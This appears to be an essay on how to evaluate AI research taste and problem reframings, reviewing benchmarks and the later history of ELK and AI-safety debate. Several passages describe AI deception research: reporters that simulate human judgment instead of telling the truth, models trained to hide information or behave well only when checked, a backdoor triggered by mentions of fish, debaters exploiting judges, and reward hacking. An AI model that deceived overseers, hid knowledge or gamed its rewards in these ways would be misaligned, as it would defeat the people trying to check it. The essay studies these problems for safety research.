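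Mao also shows that small samples can easily mislead. In a sample of ten questions per method, later papers had taken up at least 90 percent of the questions from every method except random selection, so the measure did not seem to distinguish between the better methods. With 125 questions from most methods, clear differences appeared. Later papers overturned the premises of 10 percent of one method's questions and 3.2 percent of another's, and Mao calculates that confirming this difference would take about 209 questions from each.

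### Judges who already know the answer

A historical test is fair only if the judge doesn't know what happened next. Any recent language model has probably read about ELK, and telling it to forget does not work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. The models still did better on events covered by their training data than on later events, and the instruction closed only 48 percent of that gap. It worked worst for politics and world affairs, which Li and colleagues attribute to heavy news coverage. Well-known reframings are likely to have the same problem, because people have written so much about them.

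Reading the model's reasoning also isn't enough to tell whether it used knowledge it was supposed to ignore. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events slightly less often than the others, but their forecasts improved more from that knowledge.

A cleaner approach is to train a model only on old text. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has famously proposed testing whether a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on text from before 1931, but it still learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. One way this happens, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), is that later volumes of a periodical that began before 1913 can get through a date filter.

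A model trained on old text is also a weak judge. The model that Levine and colleagues trained could write only one-line programs or make small changes to examples. A judge for ELK could be trained on everything written up to November 2021, which is far more text, but the systems people most want to evaluate are newer than that.

Leakage doesn't raise every score. Zhong and colleagues found that one model's proposals matched the citations in later papers better after its training cutoff than before, apparently because the papers themselves differed. But an evaluator can't know in advance which scores leakage will affect, so the only complete protection is to wait. On August 17, 2026, Mao published 200 questions from four automatic methods, to be graded against papers from 2027 to 2030. No judge can have read those papers yet, but the result won't be available before 2031.

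### What counts as having mattered

The evaluator also has to decide which old reframings mattered. Counting later attention favors fashionable questions, as citation scores do, which Mao concedes. Even among questions made from randomly chosen papers, 73 percent drew some follow-up. Reading the later papers closely doesn't solve the problem. Two sets of human annotators labeled what had become of 90 questions, and their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two recent language models agreed with each other at 0.60, but neither agreed with the human annotators at better than 0.21. Checking the models only against each other would have made them look far more reliable than they were.

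The reframings that did not matter are just as hard to choose. An evaluator needs the forgotten ones, which are the hardest to find, and some may have failed only because nobody tried them. If the evaluator picks obviously weak ones instead, the test becomes too easy. In *The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact* (Sternberg, Todhunter and colleagues, 2020), students sorted 20 abstracts into ten from studies that psychology textbooks cite and ten from studies that hardly anybody had cited. The students generally rated the influential studies as less creative, probably because they seemed less new. A reframing that everyone has since adopted may also look obvious.

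### Blind ratings of rival problem statements

Experts could instead compare new problem statements without waiting to see how later research turns out. An evaluator would collect several statements of the same concern, rewrite them in the same style and at the same length, remove the names, and have experts rate each one independently before discussing it. Removing the names would keep experts from favoring a statement because it came from a famous laboratory. The statements would have to be new, because experts would still recognize a well-known one such as ELK.

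*SGHA* (2026) includes a form for rating research problems on criteria such as clarity, scope, and whether someone could turn the problem into a theorem or a benchmark. The imaginary project on reporting surprise could score as well as ELK on all of these, so the form would need another question about how much of the original danger would remain if somebody solved the problem completely.

Experts will disagree, but averaging helps. If two experts' ratings typically have a correlation of 0.3, the average ratings of two panels of six would have a correlation of

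(6 × 0.3) / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 0.72.

This assumes that the experts make different mistakes. If they all learned the same frame as students, a larger panel will only repeat their shared preference more consistently. Recording the ratings and comparing them years later with what happened would show whether the experts were right, but that again requires waiting and deciding what mattered.

Yang and colleagues suggest a faster check. They would give a system a question with a known defect and see whether the system fixes it. The defect could be a goal that only stands in for the real one, or measurements that cannot distinguish between two explanations. The SmartVault, with its video ratings and easy training cases, has both defects. An evaluator could score the fix within minutes. But whoever plants a defect must already know a better question, so the check covers only the kinds of mistakes people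 already recognize.

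## Whether current tests of research taste miss reframings

Of the published tests, TASTE comes closest to a decision that people in alignment make, which is choosing which of two safety proposals to pursue. Baig and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals answering 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A judge must pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick it 77 percent of the time. In August 2026 the best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time, and most of the others did little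 better than guessing.

### Models that stick to the question

A reframing can look like a poor answer to the original question, and the models in this test often judged proposals by how well they answered the question. Baig and colleagues told the researchers that every proposal answered its question well enough and that they should judge the ideas instead. The models received the same instruction but often didn't follow it. In 42 percent of cases where both proposals answered the same question, the models' written reasons rested mainly on how well each proposal answered it. The figure was 5 percent when the proposals answered different questions.

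Baig and colleagues then hid the question. The table gives the accuracy of the five models behind these percentages.

| Model | Same question, shown | Same question, hidden | Different questions, shown | Different questions, hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 31% | 47% | 69% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 33% | 44% | 59% | 61% |
| Opus 5 | 22% | 39% | 52% | 59% |
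| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Average | 29% | 47% | 59% | 59% |

Hiding the question raised the average by 17 points on same-question pairs and made no difference to it on the others.

A judge that chooses proposals by how well they fit the question could pass over a reframing. Suppose someone working on the SmartVault problem asks how to help raters notice that a video shows a fake diamond. One proposal would train the raters on doctored videos, and another would train the model to report whether the diamond is real. The judge would choose the first because it answers the question more directly. The second would do more to protect the diamond if it worked, but it wouldn't help raters notice anything in a video.

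The sample is too small to prove that models penalize reframings in this way. Only 18 pairs share a question, so a gain of 17 points amounts to about three pairs, and a model that guessed could easily score from 27 to 73 percent. Sixteen of the 19 models did better without the question and two did worse, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they all judged the same 18 pairs, and a few odd pairs would affect every model. The five models in the table still averaged only 47 percent with the question hidden, so hiding it removed a source of error but didn't raise them above the level of guessing.

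To credit a reframing, a judge has to work out why somebody asked the question, and then whether a proposal that abandons it serves the same concern. Having models ignore the question altogether wouldn't help, because most proposals that miss a question are off topic. TASTE doesn't separately measure whether models can recognize a good reframing.

### Which proposals reached the researchers

The habit can hurt a reframing only if the data contain one, which is unlikely given how Baig and colleagues produced the proposals. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship, had Opus 4.6 work backwards to questions that might have prompted them, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question and graded them. Under its grading instructions, proposals that drift into adjacent topics, even interesting ones, "score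 terribly". In the next round, an AI agent chose three proposals per question, partly by how closely they resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues thought this made the proposals better but less novel. Even a very good proposal that replaced the question would have been unlikely to pass both rounds.

Smaller reframings might have received credit. One question describes an imaginary team whose tests show strong defenses against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, but new attacks keep getting through. The team suspects that it is measuring the wrong thing and asks what research would help. A good answer could change what counts as success, which is one part of the frame, but it would have to do so within an empirical project for one or two people over about four months. The ELK report would have fit this format poorly because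 it had no experiments and no solution.

Each researcher gave a separate score for the problem, research question and expected result, so the full dataset contains direct expert ratings of problem statements. The 92 labels, however, come from the score for the proposal overall. Baig and colleagues suggested treating this overall score as an average of the problem and approach scores, unless one mattered more in the area concerned. If one proposal gets 5 for its problem and 2 for its approach, and another gets 3 and 4, both average 3.5. The test would then exclude the pair, even though the first proposal asks a much better question.

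Researchers also often disagreed because they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. This was the main cause of 21 percent of the 129 disagreements that Baig and colleagues used a model to sort. For example, one researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step that other work could build on, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They discussed it and kept their original rankings.

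Researchers who weight the criteria differently are likely to disagree about a reframing. Suppose two researchers both rate a new frame 5 for importance, 1 for tractability and 3 for novelty, and a solid experiment 3, 5 and 3. The first puts 60 percent of the weight on importance and 20 percent on each of the others, which gives the frame 3.8 and the experiment 3.4. The second weights all three equally, which gives the frame 3.0 and the experiment about 3.7. They would label the pair in opposite ways despite agreeing on every rating.

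There is some evidence that the researchers favored unusual work more than the models did. Baig and colleagues asked the five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which a team was more likely to finish. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models judged more novel (correlations between 0.36 and 0.51) and those they judged less likely to be finished (correlations between −0.29 and −0.42). The models' own choices had almost no consistent relation to novelty. This counts against the worry that experts will always favor safe projects when they label proposals, although all the proposals had already passed through filters that favored familiar ones.

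### Predicting which method will win

The outcome tests are much larger than TASTE, and models do better on them. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and let it search earlier papers. It then predicted the winner in 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs. They also recruited 25 experts to judge a harder set of 45 pairs on language models, with alignment as one of its five topics. Groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, were right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance, while the trained system was right 64.4 percent of the time.

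A method that grew out of a reframing could appear in this test only after someone had compared it with a rival on at least three benchmarks. The judge would get credit for predicting that the method wins, but not for seeing that the new question was worth asking. The debate experiment with handwritten digits would not have qualified, because it used only one dataset.

The test does show that a trained judge can avoid bias against new methods. Wen and colleagues checked whether their system was less accurate when the newer idea won, and found little difference. They had to design for this, because the system favored old ideas when it could read only the abstracts of earlier papers. Giving it summaries of whole papers reduced the problem.

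Mule and colleagues got similar results with a far smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards, and after training, their model picked the winner 77.1 percent of the time, against 61.1 percent for GPT-5. They included only leaderboards with at least two entries, so a new question that only one paper has posed cannot appear. This excludes most reframings when a judgment would be most useful, before several groups have accepted the question and begun competing on it.

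Without training, GPT-4.1 was close to guessing on Wen and colleagues' test, but after training on thousands of past results it judged better than the experts. This bears on whether reframings can be scored, because no similar set of past results exists for them.

### Continuing somebody else's project

Reframings might seem more likely to appear in a test of research directions. Trehan and Chopra built such a test from 19 machine learning papers. They showed eight models 80 pairs, each containing a paper's recommended next step and an alternative, in both orders. The models chose the recommended step both times in 45 to 67.5 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 percent. They chose the alternative both times in 15 to 36 percent. In a small pilot, people saw each pair in only one order and chose the recommended step in 61 percent of 95 answers.

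A reframing could appear here if the authors recommended one. It was unlikely to appear as the alternative, because a model first checked that each alternative was a plausible next step toward the stated research goal. Someone who thought the goal was mistaken would have no option that fit their view. Each direction is also a single sentence, which leaves no room for the argument behind it. For example, a proposal to ask a model what it knows would appear without an explanation of why better cameras are not enough.

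Trehan and Chopra sorted the steps that models preferred into five types: new methods, better infrastructure or data, larger scale or wider use of a finding, practical applications, and explanations of how something works. None of these types involves changing the question. In the most common disagreement (55 of 169 cases), the authors preferred better infrastructure or data while the model preferred a new method.

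They also deleted the research goal from the instructions in these 169 cases. The models mostly kept their choices, and where they didn't, they usually became inconsistent instead of switching to the authors' option. Two Gemini models kept only about half of their choices. The stated goal therefore seems to have had less influence here than the question did in TASTE, but the comparison is rough because one option came from the project's own authors and the other had already passed a check for fitting the goal.

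Another approach is to hide part of a finished paper and see whether a model can work out what the researchers did next. In one small experiment, seven models saw the main finding of each of four safety papers and had up to 64 attempts to propose the missing experiments. Between them, they found all 8 experiments from one paper, 11 of 12 from another, 7 of 9 from a third, and only 2 of 7 from the fourth.

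That fourth paper showed that a model trained on a mixture of harmless and poisonous recipes can look safe until a question mentions fish or the sea. The five experiments that no model proposed all connected this result to inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted. Making that connection is closer to reframing than adding another control experiment is, because it turns a curious finding into a question about whether a safety technique works. The models' failure therefore suggests that they may struggle with reframing, but the evidence comes from one paper. Several of their proposals that matched none of the paper's experiments also looked reasonable. The scoring credits only matches, so a model that suggested a better question than the paper's would get no credit for it.

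### Citations and reviewers

Citation tests don't need a shared goal, so reframings can appear in them. Tong and colleagues drew their pairs from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. The debate paper is on arXiv, but the ELK report isn't, because it came out as an online document. Given only titles and abstracts, their best trained judge picked the more cited paper in 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4, with no special training, did so in 81.6 percent.

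If other researchers took up a reframing, the label would favor the paper that introduced it. But a judge could score well overall without being able to recognize such papers. If, for example, 10 of the 1,000 pairs involved a reframing, a judge that got all ten wrong would lose only one percentage point. An earlier citation test was even less likely to credit reframings. It kept only 38 papers, all on reinforcement learning algorithms for improving mathematics, coding and reasoning, and counted citations over the first 15 months.

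Counting citations over only a few years may be especially unfair to unusual work. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) measured a paper's novelty by whether its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, allowing for how difficult the combination was. The study tracked citations to more than a million articles from 2001 across all fields. Moderately novel papers were significantly more likely than others to be among the most cited only when the study counted citations for at least nine years. Funders and universities typically count them for two or three. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors 18 percent lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor measures how often other papers cite its articles.

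If reframings in alignment gained recognition this slowly, citation counts would not be a fair measure of debate until 2027, or of ELK until the end of 2030. But new combinations of journals in a paper's references are only a rough sign of a new question. A paper can cite an unfamiliar field to borrow a technique, and a reframing can draw on the same references as other papers in its field.

Reviewers may delay unusual work before anyone can cite it. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) presents evidence from about 700,000 publications that more novel manuscripts take longer to go from submission to acceptance. The comparison includes only accepted papers, so it cannot show how many novel ones journals rejected.

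The papers reviewers regard as novel may also not be the ones that change a question. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that reviewers gave a paper higher scores for the novelty of its empirical findings when more of its references were recent, and lower scores when more were old. The association with scores for technical novelty was negligible. These are correlations, and a paper with many old references may really be less original. Even so, a paper like the one on debate could score lower for novelty because it took its central analogy from decades-old work in complexity theory.

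A reviewer's background may also influence ratings. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied how people evaluate frontier research projects, focusing on the distance between the knowledge in a proposal and the evaluator's expertise. Researchers in TASTE also sometimes rated proposals outside their specialties, although Baig and colleagues kept only ratings given with strong confidence. Confidence is an imperfect safeguard for reframings, because a specialist may feel sure that the established question is the right one.

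The evidence here doesn't show that experts generally reject new questions, and the researchers in TASTE leaned toward proposals that looked more novel. But the evidence on journals and citations suggests that anyone who trains a judge on publication or citation records should check separately how it treats unusual work.

### IdeaTaste and the case that approaches matter more

IdeaTaste is the main evidence that choosing what to study is not AI systems' biggest weakness. Zhong and colleagues had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. The human baseline was how well those papers matched one another. The proposals reached about 26 percent of that baseline for the literature they cited and 18 percent for their ideas.

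To see where the ideas fell short, Zhong and colleagues then labeled each proposal and paper on automating research with its task and method. When agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash received assigned topics and could read one another's proposals, they covered nearly all of the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. Even when agents took up the same problem as a human paper, they seldom proposed the same solution. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding a community's directions than at turning them into concrete approaches.

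Expert reviewers' ratings supported the same conclusion. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 human papers on a 100-point scale without being told which were which. The proposals scored only 4 points lower on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. If this pattern is general, a test of approaches measures the more serious weakness, and its inability to credit a reframing matters less than the critics believe.

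The detailed results make the contrast less clear. Zhong and colleagues compared ideas part by part and published the breakdown for two models. The table gives the share of 2026 papers that had a match for each part, averaged over the four research areas and the four ways they briefed the agents.

| Part of the idea | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
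| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | 24.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Motivation | 35.9% | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| Approach | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 5.0% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

Both models and people matched problems far more often than approaches, because two papers can easily share a problem and solve it differently. Dividing each model's figure by the human one gives a fairer comparison. Llama 4 Scout reached 26 percent of the human level on problems and 31 percent on approaches, so it was not especially weak on approaches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 8 percent on problems, 5 percent on approaches and 1 percent on research plans. It got worse as the details became more specific, but it was already far behind on problems. Covering a task such as "evaluating AI scientists" is much easier than finding the particular problem within it that people thought worth solving.

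If a 2026 paper reframed a problem, IdeaTaste would give some credit to an agent that arrived at the same problem. The scoring gives more weight to parts that rarely match. Each part's weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that have a match on that part. In machine learning systems, for example, p is 0.283 for problems and 0.040 for approaches, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6. An agent that found the new problem but solved it differently would therefore score much lower than one that matched only the approach.

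An agent might also propose a good reframing that nobody published between January and August 2026, which would count as a failure to match. Zhong and colleagues anticipated this objection and had the reviewers score unmatched proposals separately. The unmatched proposals trailed the human papers by 26 points in expected success, while matched proposals trailed by 15, so most unmatched proposals were probably weak rather than ahead of their time.

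This is a serious result, but it is about averages, and one excellent reframing among the 48 unmatched proposals would hardly have changed them. The reviewers also thought the unmatched proposals were less likely to work, but not that they would contribute much less. The gap in the contribution rating was 9 points, against 8 for matched proposals. The reviewers identified 86 percent of the proposals as AI-generated, so they often knew what they were rating without being told.

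IdeaTaste supports the view that models need to get better at devising approaches in ordinary machine learning research, but it does not show that they choose problems well. None of its four areas is alignment, where people disagree more about what would count as progress.

### Judging objections to a position

A test of philosophical argument comes closer than most tests of research taste to measuring the skill of checking a frame. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests for questions that experiments and proofs cannot settle. The largest has 560 short texts, each defending a position on a subject such as decision theory or the risks of advanced AI, and 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates each argument, and the test compares the model's ratings with human experts' ratings. The other two tests check whether a model's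 beliefs are consistent and whether it can answer multiple-choice questions about decision theory.

Ratings of arguments make up 60 percent of the index and each of the other tests 20 percent. Because human raters are not perfectly consistent, Cooper and colleagues expect that even ideal ratings would score about 85 out of 100. The highest realistic score on the whole index is therefore about

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

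In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, and scores had been rising steadily since late 2024.

A reframing could appear in the largest test as a position to attack. If the position were a defense of the imaginary project on reporting surprise, a model would score well by giving a high rating to the objection that a well-hidden theft surprises nobody, which requires recognizing a gap in a connecting argument. An objection could also attack the question itself, but the model only has to judge objections that somebody has already written, and it gets no credit in the index for proposing a better question. The same researcher also rated almost all the arguments, so a model could score well by learning one person's standards.

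Skill at judging arguments may not carry over to choosing research. Opus 5 led the index but scored 51 percent on TASTE, about the same as guessing, while Fable 5 scored lower on the index and led on TASTE. With only 92 pairs in TASTE, chance could explain the difference between the two models. But finding the flaw in an argument and judging which project deserves four months of work may also be largely separate abilities, in which case a test of reframing would have to measure both.

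## What became of the subproblems opened by eliciting latent knowledge and debate

Defenders of ELK and debate propose judging each by how far researchers have got with the narrower problems it opened, and both are old enough for that test. The debate paper came out in May 2018 and the ELK report in December 2021. ELK can also be checked against forecasts from Christiano and colleagues, who expected significant progress by the end of 2022. Christiano gave a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture.

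### The contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for solutions to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in January and February 2022. The goal, according to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, was a training strategy for which ARC could not think of a counterexample. ARC received 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that a proposal handled every counterexample ARC had published so far, not that it solved ELK, and ARC then described a new counterexample that defeated it.

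Some entrants wanted to reward a reporter for giving varied answers. Suppose two plans lead to the same video, but the diamond is safe under one and stolen under the other. The human simulator gives the same answer both times and the direct translator gives two different ones, so a reward for variety should favor the translator. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that treats the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It uses them to pick one of the situations that a viewer would consider possible, so its answers vary independently of what happened to the diamond.

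Another idea was to penalize answers that change suddenly when the world changes only a little. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, taking half as long each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching could notice. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth and tenth attempts, but the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". To apply the penalty, developers need to know when the world has changed only a little, and the predictor may not store the world in a form that shows this. If it stores a list of sentences, for example, adding the word "not" to one of them barely changes the list, even though it describes a large change in the vault.

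The most popular prizewinning idea was to train a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task. ARC worried that the reporter would pass coded information to the other AI in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

ARC received 197 proposals, and its counterexamples covered about 90 percent of them. Most of the proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much they would converge. Counting attempts can therefore mislead as a measure of tractability, because there were far fewer independent ideas than proposals.

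### ARC changes the question again

In November 2022, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed a different approach. Researchers would take cases where the diamond really stays in the vault and use the predictor's own computation to find a mechanistic explanation of why it predicts a diamond on camera. If the predictor models physics in detail, the explanation might be that light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. The researchers would then check whether that explanation still applies to a new plan. If a robber swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation fails, because the original atoms have moved.

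In this second reframing, people need to know only whether a familiar prediction has come about for the usual reason, so the model no longer has to translate its concepts into theirs. ARC split the work into three problems: defining what counts as an explanation, using explanations to spot abnormal cases, and finding explanations automatically. It thought there was a good chance that nobody could find such explanations, by this plan or any other.

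Christiano's forecast is therefore hard to grade. By the end of 2022 nobody had solved ELK for the worst case, and ARC had replaced its main approach with one whose central concept still lacked a definition. The 25 percent forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.06 (0.25²) if a strict grader decides that this was not major progress, and about 0.56 (0.75²) if a generous grader decides that the picture had changed. The broader forecast, of progress toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard, would be hard to prove wrong.

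The new subproblems proved hard too. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a prize for answering two questions about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, nobody submitted a complete solution, and the main lesson was that ARC had probably not overlooked a simple one.

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's agenda from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of it. One of his objections, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), concerns facts that have no further explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" simply because people write it that way. If researchers may accept some patterns without explanation, they might also accept "the model behaves well when asked", and so miss a model that behaves well only during training. ARC replied on the same page in 2026 that it now intends to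 explain everything that happens inside the computation and to take only facts about the outside data as given. It called this new position bolder and easier to prove wrong.

### Estimating without trusting samples

By 2026 ARC was working mainly on the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that, for any type of network, estimating a network's average behavior from its weights can be at least as accurate as running it on sample inputs, for the same amount of computation. The claim is about the average over many networks with random weights.

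Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate with prime factors. Give each number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of the numbers and finds 520 with an even number and 480 with an odd number. Someone who relies on sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates

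(520 − 480) / 1,000 = 0.04.

A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that the two kinds are equally common and that one number's value gives no information about another's. The checked numbers then count only for themselves:

(520 − 480) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

ARC wants estimates of this kind because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone checks, so researchers can't safely assume that it would behave well on the rest.

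The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type of network with random weights. A researcher there wrote that in 2025 ARC made conceptual and theoretical progress at its fastest pace since 2022. But training builds structure into a network's weights, and ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe and use such structure. ARC has mostly put off work on anomaly detection, the step that was supposed to solve ELK. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody has turned this step into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that probably nobody at ARC can spell out how it would work.

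Christiano has since returned to ARC as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but puts the chance that people can find them with reasonable resources below 50 percent. In 2021, he gave a 50 percent chance that ELK has a worst-case solution. Such a solution could exist without ARC finding it in time, so the lower figure doesn't show that he has become more pessimistic.

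### Versions of ELK that people can test

While ARC worked on theory, other researchers took up versions of the problem that they could test on real language models. What a model writes can differ from what it has learned. *Article Review* gives the example of a model that writes, in Danish, that it doesn't speak Danish. Researchers therefore looked for a "truth direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates statements it represents as true from those it represents as false.

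In December 2022 Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues published a way to find one without any labeled answers. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trained a small probe to read the model's activity and give each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training reduced the quantity

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. A probe scores 0.01 if it gives 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 if it gives 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 if it gives 0.9 and 0.8. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built its ELK project on this method.

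Properties other than truth can also belong to exactly one statement in each pair. One is "what a typical person would believe". A probe that tracks this is another human simulator, and it can score just as well. In December 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula, and showed experimentally that probes would track an irrelevant word the researchers had added to the text.

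Tests on models trained to give false answers were more encouraging. Also in December 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on Alice's questions and used them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between the Alice and Bob prompts in how well true statements could be distinguished from false ones, and 75 percent when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. In the same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four sets of test cases for measurement tampering, in which every measurement indicates that something happened and a detector must determine whether it did. Their methods beat simple ones on most of the sets but fell well short of the best possible score.

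Researchers have since turned to uncovering information that models are trained to hide. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it, and compared ways for an auditor to uncover it. In most of their settings, writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting it continue worked better than reading the model's internal activity.

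All of this work addresses an easier problem than the one in the ELK report. The researchers knew the right answers, and people could easily understand the hidden facts. In 2022 ARC suggested experiments on an easy version, set in a small simulated world where a robber tries to push a diamond over the edge. It said that simply training a model to tell theft from safety should work there, because training in so simple a world would probably find the translator at least as easily as the human simulator. A probe that succeeds in such a world could still fail on a predictor whose concepts have no human equivalent.

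### The worst case and its connecting argument

The clearest result on the original problem is negative. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formally defined ELK, using a causal diagram to represent the system's environment. In their example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and developers ask it whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. As in the SmartVault, an honest agent and one that predicts the developers' judgments can both get perfect scores, even if the developers never make a mistake in training.

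Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every possible change in its environment. They prove that a training strategy that can't favor one robustly capable agent over another may produce the one that simulates the evaluation. So no strategy that relies only on feedback about behavior can guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't exclude a strategy that produces honest agents most of the time, or one that examines the model's internal computation. Christiano and colleagues had expected from the start that a solution would need to examine that computation, so they were not relying on behavioral feedback alone.

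The ELK report gives a better argument than most for why solving the worst case might make powerful AI safe. A solution would have to cover only plain facts, such as whether the people on camera are alive and well or whether someone has replaced them with actors. Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this would be enough, because AI systems could keep people safe while people left the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

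They also described a case that this argument does not cover. A brilliant manipulator chooses a ten-second advertisement, and five years later someone who saw it decides to spend their life making paperclips. Nobody was ever in danger and every camera showed the truth, so honest answers to plain questions would reveal nothing. They tentatively suggested comparing this person with the versions of the same person who would have seen other advertisements, nearly all of whom would think making paperclips was a bad idea. This comparison requires a model that can answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and they thought getting those answers could plausibly remain an open problem even after ELK was solved.

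### Debate after 2018

The most important subproblem, whether honest debaters win in front of real judges, had to wait for better language models. In the meantime, OpenAI held debates between people. In December 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, a long chain of steps containing a flaw that neither side could find.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, recounts the experiments that followed. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about long texts they had no time to read. Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 by letting the debaters read the whole text and quote from it, while the judge saw only the quotations. Human judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy,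 in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60 percent with neither text nor debate to 88 percent with a debate, and the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges rose from 48 to 76 percent.

These gains are large, but the debaters had information that the judge lacked. As with the handwritten digits, one side could refute a lie by showing the judge real evidence. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave the debaters and the judge the same information in 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

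Some researchers have also used debate for its original purpose, training models. In 2024 Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were trained against copies of themselves. In 2026 Wells and colleagues raised accuracy on math problems by training with a weaker model as judge, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the same year Kenton and colleagues provided the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than training on an AI system's ratings. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

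### Making honesty affordable

The original theorem assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so it left open whether an honest debater with limited computing power could win. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered this with doubly-efficient debate. In their version an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses far more, and the judge does much less work than either.

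In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, a problem an earlier approach had left open. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each one. The prover can then challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

Suppose the prover defends a falsehood with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. In an ordinary debate the opponent has to attack a particular step, will almost certainly choose a sound one, and loses. An estimator can instead give every step a probability of 99.9 percent. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

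0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

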